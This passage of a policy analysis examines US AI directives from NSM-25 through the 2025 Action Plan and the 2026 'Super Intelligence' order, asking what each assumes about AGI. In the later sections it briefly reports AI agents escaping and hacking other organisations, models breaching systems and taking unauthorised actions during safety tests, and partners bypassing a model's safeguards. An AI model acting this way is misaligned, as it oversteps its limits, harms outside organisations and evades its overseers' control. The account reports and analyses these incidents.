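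The orders on computing power are weaker. The Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies must "consider" large-scale AI when they plan or renovate facilities, and build for frontier AI "where appropriate". The White House chief of staff must coordinate faster permits for data centres and power supplies, again without a deadline. Yet Sullivan said in his speech that the country risked falling behind unless it added "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts" of clean power in the next few years. Total US generating capacity was about 1,250 gigawatts, as Allen and Goldston of CSIS point out, so AI might account for as much as a quarter of the country's electricity consumption. They take the verb "coordinate" as an admission that Congress and the states control much of the money and the permits. If they are right, the soft wording reflects the limits of the president's authority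 and doesn't show that the drafters expected little demand.

The White House fact sheet also went further than the published memorandum on intelligence priorities. According to the fact sheet, NSM-25 made spying on competitors' operations against the American AI sector a top-tier priority, but the memorandum only orders a review and recommendations within 90 days. Officials may have settled the matter elsewhere, perhaps in a classified text.

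To protect the secrets of AI models, Biden's memorandum introduced the term "critical technical artifacts" for information that would make it much cheaper for an outsider to recreate or use a model's abilities. For present systems, this includes the model weights. The committee that reviews foreign investments must consider whether a deal would give a foreign buyer access to such information. These provisions imply that the models were already valuable, but they imply little about what the models would become. The definition does allow that future kinds of AI may depend on other artifacts.

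Biden made it a national security priority to bring in foreigners with AI skills. In *Noteworthy* (2024), a set of comments by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) on passages of the memorandum, CNAS researcher Constanza Vidal Bustamante took this as a sign of haste. She reasoned that training Americans takes a long time, so the administration turned to people who already had the skills. This suggests officials thought the next few years would matter a great deal and expected human experts to remain scarce throughout them.

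NSM-25 requires department heads to review their guidance on AI every year. Seven departments and agencies must also report on their progress within 270 days and then annually for at least five years, which gives the memorandum a planning horizon of about 2030. Each president would have learned from the AI Safety Institute's yearly findings how capable the models had become. But the memorandum ordered no one to return to its forecast in section 1(e) and decide whether "may continue" was still the right phrase.

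### The classified annex

The memorandum has a classified annex, which Biden describes as covering additional sensitive issues, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI. An official said on a White House press call that most of the memorandum was public and that the annex "primarily addresses adversary threats". The annex must contain orders as well as analysis, because agencies have to report each year on the tasks it gives them.

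An estimate of how soon China might reach some level of AI would fit that description well, but a general forecast of AGI would fit less well because it would largely concern American companies. The officials' descriptions therefore give no particular reason to think that a date for AGI is hidden there.

### How analysts read its assumptions

Analysts at three Washington research centres, writing around the time of NSM-25's release, agreed that its subject was frontier AI. Allen and Goldston of CSIS observed that the drafters had mostly ignored the AI of 2012 to 2022, such as face recognition, which had dominated a decade of defence policy. They also thought the memorandum made public the main reason for the 2022 US controls on chip technology exports to China, which they saw as the strategic importance of frontier AI. The official justification in 2022 had been the Chinese military's use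 of advanced chips.

The strongest support for section 1(e) came from Caleb Withers, in his comments for CNAS. He called the passage critical and expected its trends to continue, so that by 2030 companies would likely train models with at least 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4. That would take almost a fourfold increase every year from GPT-4's release in 2023. Withers credited the drafters with recognising that it would be "reckless" not to prepare for dramatic advances, even in areas where existing models had disappointed. This is a generous reading, because the forecast is his own. The memorandum contains no such figure and states only that the trends "may continue".

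His colleague Paul Scharre welcomed the memorandum's acknowledgement of the trend towards larger and more general models, but worried that the government would be slow to use them. He argued that if American laboratories were only 18 to 24 months ahead of their Chinese competitors, and the Pentagon was five to ten years behind the private sector in adopting AI, the lead was of little use. His argument applies whether or not AGI is close, though it matters more the faster AI improves.

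The most sceptical comments came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Sam Bresnick noted that the memorandum did not specify which military applications the most advanced models would make possible. He saw potential in military decision-making and logistics, but thought it was largely unproven. The memorandum also left out smaller models and the computing hardware carried on drones, which already had many applications.

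Bresnick and Withers disagree about how much weight to give the trend in AI progress relative to results so far. If the drivers in section 1(e) keep working, it makes sense to concentrate on frontier models now, because a rival may have them too by the time they prove themselves on the battlefield. If progress levels off, the drafters will have neglected the cheap, narrow tools that armies can already use. Section 1(e) allows for both outcomes, but NSM-25 as a whole is a bet on continued progress, and its orders include little of the preparation for the whole range of possibilities that Sullivan promised.

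Colin Shea-Blymyer, also at CSET, counted eight deliverables due within a year for which the AI Safety Institute was wholly or partly responsible, and warned that it lacked significant funding and staff. The deadlines might suggest that the government saw danger close at hand, while the lack of funding might suggest otherwise. But the funding is weak evidence of what the White House believed, because Congress decides the budget.

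In October 2024 these defence and technology specialists discussed NSM-25, the main US directive on AI security, in detail without mentioning AGI or asking whether the memorandum expected machines to match people. None of them therefore judged it too bold or too timid about AGI. Bresnick came closest to calling it too bold, on the military value of frontier models. Nobody called it too timid, even though Withers's own expectations went well beyond the text.

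### Rescission in June 2026

The memorandum came out less than two weeks before the presidential election. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS pointed out that any deadline after 20 January 2025 would depend on the next administration. Only two deadlines fell before that date, and they just required officials to form groups, one on buying AI and one on coordinating its use. The review of intelligence priorities was due two days after Biden left office.

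Allen and Goldston had suggested that Donald Trump, if he won, might cancel specific provisions of NSM-25 and keep the rest. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which Trump signed on his first day in office, revoked Executive Order 14110 but not NSM-25. It gave his national security adviser 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind. NSM-25 stayed formally in force for more than sixteen months after that, although many of its definitions came from the revoked order.

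Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026, when he signed a replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The privacy group EPIC was among the critics who objected to the loss of safeguards, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called NSM-25 "outdated" and blamed it for ideological mandates that slowed the adoption of AI and for dangerous dependence on single suppliers. Of these complaints, only "outdated" could apply to the forecast in section 1(e), and the White House did not explain what had gone out of date.

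## Why is America's AI Action Plan silent on AGI?

On 23 January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's main AI order, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security (Federal Register, 2025). The order does not define dominance or specify any level of AI capability. Trump gave his advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security 180 days to write a plan for achieving the policy.

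Three advisers, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, signed the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025. It makes about a hundred recommendations on subjects from chip exports to deepfakes, but never mentions AGI.

### A race without a finish line

America's AI Action Plan begins by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, which it compares to the space race. The Moon landing gave the space race an obvious end, but the plan describes no equivalent for AI. It says the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and reap broad economic and military benefits. That kind of lead can shrink, and in a quotation at the front of the plan, Trump calls on the country to "achieve and maintain" dominance, so even the leading country would have to keep competing.

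This differs from a race to build AGI first, because the winner is the country whose chips, models and applications the rest of the world uses. Dean Ball, who wrote most of the drafts as an adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, explained the idea in *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast recorded a few weeks after the plan was published. He thought the countries that set global standards would be those whose products other people found useful enough to copy. The White House accordingly judged that the main bottleneck in 2025 was slow adoption by large, established organisations, more than any shortage of models. America could win by this measure without better AI than it already had.

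### What the text contains

The terms "AGI", "artificial general intelligence", "superintelligence" and "loss of control" do not appear in the plan's 23 pages. The plan contains no probabilities or future years, and it has no equivalent of the passage in Biden's NSM-25 on why AI was likely to keep improving. It describes its goals as suitable for "near-term execution" but sets no end date, so it has no clear planning horizon.

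America's AI Action Plan is much less reserved about transformative AI. Trump's quotation credits new technologies with the potential to "reshape the global balance of power", and the introduction promises an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once, which is close to a definition of transformative AI. But the plan also promises that AI will improve Americans' lives by "complementing their work—not replacing it", which is hard to square with AI that matches people across most cognitive work. That promise is less certain than it sounds, because a few pages later the plan recommends rapid retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI and a research hub to plan for a range of possible effects on employment.

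A few phrases in America's AI Action Plan hint at what its drafters expected of AI. The plan says the most powerful systems might pose new national security risks "in the near future" and refers to the "vastly expanded capabilities" AI could have later. It calls the present an "early stage", though only to argue against regulating. It also says future breakthroughs might transform AI as much as large language models did, and recommends funding research into new approaches. None of these passages says how capable AI will become or when.

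The plan has no review clause, though the White House asks officials to update some parts of it, such as the tests of dangerous abilities and the comparisons of how quickly rival militaries adopt AI. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview published in September 2025, Ball called the plan a snapshot in time and said some recommendations were vague because he couldn't settle the details in three months.

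### Would the plan make sense without AGI?

Several of the plan's recommendations would matter a great deal if very capable AI were close, and the most important concern testing. The White House asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, to work with developers to test whether frontier models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It reasons that risks in American models are probably a preview of what adversaries will soon have. This is the closest the plan comes to a forecast, and it concerns specific dangers that could appear well before AGI. The list omits the two abilities in NSM-25's tests that are most relevant to AGI: acting maliciously without human direction and automating the development of other models.

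The plan comes closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers in a section on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness. It says the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and recommends a research programme led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm. The reason it gives is that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence, where lives are at stake, which would justify the research even if AI stopped improving. Ball also had a stranger problem in mind. He told The Cognitive Revolution that OpenAI's o3 model knew it was talking to someone who had worked on AI policy at the White House, and that nobody understood how this affected its answers.

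On biosecurity, the White House recommends that all institutions with federal research funding buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. It wants to enforce this rather than rely on voluntary promises, and to give suppliers a way to share information about suspicious customers. The recommendation assumes only that AI might help someone make a pathogen, and screening would be useful even against people without AI.

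The recommendation on data centres relies most openly on assumptions about future AI. The White House wants military and intelligence data centres that can resist the most capable foreign states, partly because of those "vastly expanded capabilities". But Ball told Statecraft that this covers only facilities that serve the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies. Private companies hold the weights of the leading models, and the plan offers them collaboration with the government on security. If the government expected private companies to have AGI within a few years, it would probably have wanted more than collaboration.

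The science section contains a less obvious bet on AI progress. The White House recommends investing in automated laboratories that researchers can use remotely. Ball hoped that AI agents would be able to run experiments in them within a few years, and acknowledged significant safety issues. The laboratories would be useful in any case, but far more useful if AI could soon do much of a scientist's thinking. Even this recommendation doesn't depend on such AI, because the drafters expected the AI era to need more scientific and engineering research.

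### Why the drafters left AGI out

The plan gives no reason for the omission, so the best evidence comes from Ball, who left government soon after the plan appeared and spoke about it at length. He is well placed to explain it, but he was defending his own work. He has since joined OpenAI to build a team on frontier AI policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

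One possible reason is that senior officials doubted AI would be transformative. Ball, the plan's main drafter, told The Cognitive Revolution that a good number of people in the administration were convinced AI would be extremely transformative, and a good number thought it would turn out to be hype. He couldn't estimate the proportions because he had mostly worked with the believers. He was a believer himself, though he found AGI a nebulous concept and doubted that AI with a person's flexibility, able to learn from as few examples, was especially close. But he was confident that companies would build what he called a cognitive Boeing 737 between 2027 and 2030, by which he meant something much clumsier than a bird but extremely useful. Disbelief therefore doesn't explain Ball's own choices. It may explain what his superiors were willing to sign, but his remarks are second-hand evidence of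 their views.

The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, asked Ball whether officials built timelines into their planning, for example a 25% chance that mass unemployment would begin by 2027. Ball replied that the only certain timeline was the end of the president's term on 20 January 2029. That date happened to fall close to many forecasts of powerful AI, and to the 2028 to 2030 period that officials had in mind for powering data centres. He couldn't say what people would have assumed without that coincidence. The plan's urgency is poor evidence that officials expected AGI soon, because a White House with a four-year term would hurry anyway.

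A wish to avoid Biden's vocabulary is at best a partial explanation for the plan's silence on AGI. The administration wanted to break with its predecessor. The plan calls Biden's actions on AI "dangerous" and directs officials to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from a federal guide to AI risk. Ball recalled that, a year earlier, many people on the right would have dismissed loss of control as "lefty doomer stuff". That attitude could well have kept "loss of control" out of the plan. But NSM-25 doesn't mention AGI either, so leaving it out did nothing to set Trump apart from Biden. The plan also kept the term "frontier AI" and much of Biden's testing agenda, and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, endorsed it on Labenz's podcast.

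Ball says the silence was a drafting choice. He wanted a list of things the government could credibly do, and said it was pointless to answer "unanswerable things" or to pretend to Americans that officials could. He told Statecraft that agencies had to be able to begin each recommendation at once, with the legal powers and money they already had. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that works on risks from AI, he worried that governing too early would lock society into a bad arrangement. These statements suggest he deliberately chose measures that would be sensible on any timeline.

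That preference didn't require silence on AGI, however. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank where Ball became a senior fellow after leaving government, also asked for policies "robust to a wide range of possible scenarios" in a paper on what the plan should contain. But it gave competition with China, barriers to adoption in the economy, and the unique nature of AGI as three reasons for urgency. The first two appear throughout the Action Plan, while the third is missing. Someone who wants robust policies can still write that AGI is possible and that nobody knows when it will come, as British officials had done since 2021.

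Coalition politics helps to explain the difference. Ball described Trump's supporters as including people who want less regulation, people who distrust technology companies after years of fighting over social media, and parents worried about chatbots. He advised Statecraft's readers to look for measures that get different groups "rowing in the same direction". People who disagree about AGI can all support faster permits, better tests and DNA screening, but they would be much less likely to agree on a sentence about when machines will match people, especially in a document that promises workers AI won't replace them. Ball said one prominent commentator had called the plan utopian just because it mentioned AI reading ancient scrolls, which AI had already done.

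The way Ball gathered comments also made such a sentence unlikely. He feared that a full review would squash good ideas or lead to leaks, so he sent each agency only the recommendations that concerned it, in effect running 20 to 40 separate consultations. An agency could approve a paragraph on power lines without taking a view on AGI, but an AGI forecast would have concerned every agency. Ball also knew that companies, Congress and trade negotiators react strongly to anything the government officially says.

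On this evidence, the drafting choice and the coalition explain most of the plan's silence on AGI. The two explanations are hard to separate because people who believe in AGI and people who doubt it can both accept measures that work on any timeline.

### A missed opportunity, or a sound plan without the word?

Some AI safety advocates criticised the omission. In *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, a Transformer newsletter published two days after the plan, Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute called it a "missed opportunity" to talk explicitly about loss of control. The critics' best argument is that a programme's stated purpose affects what officials do with it. If control research is meant to make military AI dependable, DARPA has no particular reason to study a model that deliberately resists its operators. And if no agency is responsible for watching for AI that automates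 AI research, officials may learn about it from the companies. Transformer also pointed out that developers did not have to evaluate their models at all.

Kelly and Martin, in *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan*, object to the AI race itself. They argue that AGI has a non-trivial possibility of threatening humanity's existence, and that precaution calls for international governance of the most advanced research. Their objection is stronger because the White House describes no result that would let the country slow down. Someone who thinks AGI is very distant will be less troubled, but the plan's drafters didn't claim that it is.

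The plan's defenders can point to its safety measures, which surprised many safety advocates who had expected the White House to ignore the risks altogether. The plan includes research on interpretability and control, a continuing role for CAISI, DNA screening, and support for checking the location of advanced chips to enforce export controls. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Transformer that the plan was popular because it recognised that safety and innovation "aren't conflicting values". If Ball needed the support of people who thought AGI was hype, he might have lost some of these measures by raising it. The defenders can also cite the advice in *Superintelligence Strategy* to keep the term "AGI" out of policy.

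They are right about most of the substance, but not about the missing tests. The plan covers two of that paper's three warning signs, cyberattacks and biological weapons, but leaves out autonomous AI research. The White House could have had CAISI add tests for autonomous AI research without using the term AGI or offending AGI skeptics.

### What the government carried out

*America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institution, checks the plan's 103 recommendations against the public record up to 27 August 2026. The administration had completed a public output for seven, partly carried out 54 and was still working on nine. The other 33 couldn't be verified from public sources, though departments may have acted on them. Departments did best on recommendations they could satisfy by issuing a document. *One Year Later*, a review by the trade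 publication GovCIO Media, focuses on new programmes in infrastructure, research, the workforce and government technology, which fits the plan's emphasis on adoption.

Progress on the recommendations that matter most for advanced AI was mixed:

- **Testing.** CAISI published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary assessment with Britain's AI Security Institute of the cyber abilities of a third, Kimi K3. The public record doesn't show whether agencies use the results.
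- **Biosecurity.** The Wilson Center found no new government-wide enforcement of DNA screening and no system for suppliers to share information. A framework from 2024, which relies on suppliers to attest that they comply, was still in force.
- **Data centres.** The standards agency, NIST, issued a first draft on threats to the computing environments of AI data centres. The agency responsible for nuclear weapons opened its first cloud service for secret data.
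- **Automated laboratories.** The National Science Foundation announced a network worth $400 million, four times the figure Ball had mentioned a year earlier.

The Wilson Center's written account gives no news of the DARPA programme on interpretability and control.

Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, judge that the plan's emphasis on national security seems prescient after major advances in cyber and autonomous abilities, but that the White House's response has departed from the plan. The plan had promised to export American models to every country willing to join an American alliance, but in June 2026 the administration temporarily restricted foreigners' access to a new Anthropic model after the company's partners reported ways to bypass the model's safeguards.

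## What do the White House directives of 2026 assume?

Trump signed two directives on AI in the first week of June 2026 and a third in September. The June directives are an executive order on the security of new models and the memorandum that replaced Biden's NSM-25. Like the Action Plan, they give no date for reaching any level of AI. The September order renames all AI "Super Intelligence". A reader who knows the technical meaning of the term could think the order announces that machines have overtaken people, and its opening section somewhat encourages that reading.

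### Early access to the next models

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, whose text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about computer security. Trump gave agencies 30 days to strengthen their own defences and to form a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, that finds flaws in software and distributes the fixes. He gave them 60 days to design a way for the government to see the most capable models early. It has four steps:

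1. Officials build a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would qualify.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
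4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to protect critical infrastructure before everyone else has it.

Every step is voluntary, and Trump added that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence or permit for new models. An earlier draft included a request for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

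A 30-day head start is useful only if the new model can find flaws that defenders would otherwise miss, and if attackers will soon have something similar. The order therefore assumes that strong hacking ability is near or already here. It implies much less about AGI, because its benchmark measures only hacking. The tests in Biden's NSM-25 also covered automated AI research. Under Trump's order, a system able to do most of a laboratory's research would qualify only if it was also good at hacking. It probably would be, since both depend on programming, but the order would cover it only because of that overlap.

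OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed to a framework at the White House on 4 August, three days after the deadline. The administration does not plan to publish it, so outsiders know about it from reporting such as Nolan's (2026) *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though one of Nolan's sources said that officials had not clearly defined either condition. It seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download, including the Chinese releases that worry Washington most.

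Officials also reportedly asked companies to submit models that are nearly ready for launch instead of early versions. That timing suits a government worried about what outsiders might do with a released model. Earlier review would better address the risk of AI resisting control or speeding up AI research, because a company can use its own model for months before launching it. Nolan notes that an unreleased model was involved when OpenAI's agents escaped and hacked other organisations that summer. The framework does place some limits on internal use, since companies' own employees would have only limited access to the model during the review.

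Critics attacked the framework from opposite sides. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, complained that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime", which Trump had ruled out. The secrecy also hides the best evidence of what officials expect, the NSA's threshold for the ability at which the government starts to worry. Anyone who knew that threshold could compare it with existing models and see how near officials think the danger is.

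### The memorandum that replaced NSM-25

Trump opened NSPM-11, signed on 5 June, by predicting that AI will be "among the most transformative technologies to national security" in American history. Biden's forecast used the less certain "may". Trump's prediction concerns AI's effects on armies and intelligence agencies and gives no time frame, so it could come true even if AI stopped improving now and the military spent twenty years learning to use existing systems. Like the Action Plan, the memorandum does not discuss whether AI will keep improving.

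Trump's reasons for hurrying concern the present, such as rivals' existing use of AI for military and intelligence work. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) adds that agencies must adopt AI faster "to meet surging demand".

Most of the orders had deadlines of 90 or 120 days, which fell on 3 September and 3 October 2026. "Secretary of War" in the table is the administration's title for the defence secretary.

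| Order | Responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Update the directive on autonomous weapons, then review it every year | Secretary of War | 90 days |
| Issue a policy on the use of AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems, White House budget office | 90 days |
| Issue a classified annex | Not stated | 90 days |
| Plan enough computing power, with high-security facilities and an AI test range | White House science adviser, budget office | 90 days |
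| Change procurement so that staff quickly get the newest models from several suppliers | Secretary of War, intelligence agencies | 120 days |
| Form partnerships to help companies protect their AI from theft | Secretaries of War and Energy, Director of National Intelligence, NSA | 120 days |
| Start sharing data and models between agencies | The same four | 120 days |
| Begin to set up a reserve of outside AI experts | Office of Personnel Management | 120 days |
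| Create and run a training curriculum | Director of National Intelligence, Secretary of War | 120 days |
| Write a joint strategy on AI risk, with minimum security practices | Director of National Intelligence, Secretary of War, NSA | 120 days |
| Submit standard methods for testing AI | Secretary of War through the NSA, Director of National Intelligence | 120 days |
| Give priority to intelligence on foreign AI | Director of National Intelligence | None |
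| Bring other guidance into line, then review it every year | Heads of national security agencies | None for the first update |

None of these orders depends on AGI being close. Several are about catching up, and the procurement order's stated aim is to close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to national security staff. The reserve of experts, like Biden's drive to recruit foreigners with AI skills, makes sense if skilled people will stay scarce.

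The two yearly reviews are the strongest sign that the White House expects AI to change quickly. Trump ordered the review of the weapons directive because of the "rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems", and the review of other guidance to keep up with the state of the technology. The Action Plan does not go this far. But NSM-25 had paired its yearly reviews with a yearly report to the president on what frontier models could do, including autonomously. The testing in NSPM-11 seems mainly to cover systems the government itself uses, so although officials must keep up with AI, no one has a standing duty to tell them how it is likely to develop.

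Trump also uses a vocabulary that AI safety researchers would recognise. AI systems must be "steerable" and "controllable", the latter meaning that people can monitor and correct them. But he expects the threats to that control to come from people. Agencies must make sure that no company or adversary can switch off, weaken or secretly alter an AI system that the military relies on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of at most a year. Anyone who expected AGI soon would worry about suppliers too, but would also ask whether the system itself might refuse. The closest the memorandum comes to addressing that question is an instruction to give priority to research on steerability and control.

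EPIC, the privacy group that objected to the memorandum in June, accused the administration of giving "lip service" to constitutional rights. That dispute is about how agencies use today's AI and doesn't depend on whether AI improves.

### The order that renamed AI

Trump first promoted the new name at the United Nations on 22 September, arguing that the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. A week later he signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The Hindustan Times printed the full text in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

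Agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old words in any applicable setting. Statutes keep the old term, and agencies need not alter earlier orders or contracts, so the June directives still refer to AI.

Section 3 of the order defines SI as whatever "artificial intelligence" already meant in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, a legal commentary, summarises that provision as covering any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. A service that recommends films or a program that scores loan applications would meet the definition. According to the commentary, the order changes the government's terminology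 but not the range of technologies that federal law covers.

Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a new legal definition that "reflects the capabilities described in section 1", advise whether it should replace the existing definition of AI, and list the statutes that would need amending. The existing definition stands until Congress or a further presidential action replaces it.

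### An accord, a dialogue and a task force

On the day he signed the order, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary. Vice President JD Vance presented it as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open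 Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

The accord gained deadlines on 3 December, when officials met the six companies again. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December, each company should have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and should announce a process for its internal controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls, and a board committee should have met to review compliance.

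The controls have to monitor "the alignment of models", meaning whether a model does what its developer intends, so that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. Neither June directive mentions alignment, and the accord comes closer than either to addressing loss of control. But the accord responds to incidents that had already happened. By early August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that their models had breached other organisations' systems during safety tests, and Britain's AI Security Institute had counted 19 unauthorised actions by two models against real people and organisations during evaluations in July. The companies could agree that such incidents should stop without holding a view on AGI.

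The United States had used the new name in diplomacy a few days before the order. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed on the need for safety measures, and on 25 September the American side announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", although Beijing also said it valued Washington's use of the new term, Reuters reported. Each government could keep its own name for the talks, presumably because both names referred to AI in general.

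On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its task is to coordinate federal work so that America stays ahead. Trump gave it 120 days to report, until 1 February 2027, and nothing had appeared by early December. The Force is better placed than most bodies to produce a forecast, because Clayton oversees the agencies that estimate likelihoods for the president, but its task doesn't require one.

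When Trump announced the Force, he said many people think AI will affect human development more than the industrial revolution did, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). That is nearly the definition of transformative AI, and it is a larger claim about AI's effects than any in the three directives, though he credited it to others and did not say when this would happen.

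### Has superintelligence arrived, or only the word?

The order's opening section contains the best evidence that the White House means "Super Intelligence" literally. Trump writes that frontier systems do "much more than imitate or automate" parts of human intelligence, and that as they improve they "increasingly represent" a new era of Super Intelligence. According to a White House fact sheet cited in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the name conveys the "true capabilities" of technologies that companies are developing today. The administration has a reasonable point, because researchers chose "artificial intelligence" seventy years ago for a field that had achieved very little, and few of them would have predicted the models of 2026.

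But the abilities that Trump lists are all ways of helping people. He says the new systems "amplify human ingenuity" and open up new forms of creativity, so that Americans can do what was impossible before. He does not claim anywhere in the section that a system outperforms people at anything, while Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires outperforming them at nearly everything. Even if the order is a claim about capability, the claim is only that AI has become very useful. The words "increasingly" and "era" also make it hard to say what would prove the claim wrong.

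Officials' use of the term supports the same reading. The White House applied it to America.gov, a website where people can ask questions about government services, which runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. On 2 December the NSA and two other agencies issued a statement on recent discoveries by American "SI" companies that affect the security of some cryptography. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, expected SI capabilities to come into general use, including by criminals, and advised industry and government to speed up their upgrades. This advice is sensible for powerful AI, but it would be strangely calm if the agencies meant machines that far surpass people across most cognitive work.

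The accord is less useful as evidence of whether the White House believes superintelligence has arrived, because Trump opposes slowing AI down and might sign the same accord even if he believed it had. If he didn't oppose slowing it down, an accord that relies on self-policing, with a first committee meeting four months away, might suggest that he doesn't hold that belief.

Most critics have taken the name change for marketing. The Hindustan Times describes it as an attempt to improve AI's reputation, and cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, points out that the new name was already a technical term. Others object to making it mandatory. In October Trump wrote that the White House considers anyone who uses the old term "THE ENEMY" (quoted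 in Hindustan Times, *'Accuracy in language'*). On 28 November he announced that Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, would soon require the new term. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) reports that the SEC could use staff guidance, but that a binding rule would need a formal process and might violate the constitutional protection of free speech.

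IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* collects reactions to that post. Billy Binion of Reason magazine compared Trump's demand to the language policing that conservatives dislike in progressives, and the former Republican congressman Adam Kinzinger said he would disregard anyone who endorsed the phrase. None of the critics it quotes argued that superintelligence has not arrived. They seem to have read the order as a change of label, and the definition and officials' use of the word support that reading.

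The label still causes problems. American officials who want to warn colleagues about superintelligence in the technical sense now have no official word for it, because the obvious one also covers film recommendations. Foreign analysts who search American documents for signs of concern will find the phrase everywhere. If the SEC makes the term compulsory, companies will have to tell investors that ordinary software is Super Intelligence, even though part of the SEC's job is to stop companies from exaggerating.

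### The overdue definition

Kratsios's proposal was due on 28 November, the day of Trump's post about the SEC. By 4 December there was no public report that he had delivered it, but he may have done so privately, since he owes it to the president, not to the public.

A definition of superintelligence (SI) will be hard to draft. Section 1 of the order describes new creativity and limitless opportunities, which a court could not use to decide which computer programs count as SI. The White House has also asked for a definition that reflects the "continuously advancing technological frontier", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Trump orders federal use of 'super intelligence' over 'AI'*. Such a definition would cover different systems every year, as the term "frontier AI" does. Kratsios could avoid the difficulty by keeping the existing text's breadth, but SI would then still mean AI. If he instead sets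 a level of ability, the White House will have to decide whether any existing model reaches it, which will give the United States an official position on whether superintelligence exists.

Only Congress can put either version into law. Mondaq expects the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, the CHIPS and Science Act and the laws that authorise federal AI research to be candidates for amendment. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Some of them want to outlaw what they call superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban six days before Trump signed his order. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the ban as aimed at one type of AI,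 but the executive branch's present definition of superintelligence would cover every type.

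## What do US defence and intelligence strategies expect?

The Pentagon's defence strategies from 2023 to 2026 give no date for AGI. The intelligence agencies' public assessment from 2025 includes a date that many readers could mistake for an AGI forecast.

### Defence strategies from 2023 to 2026

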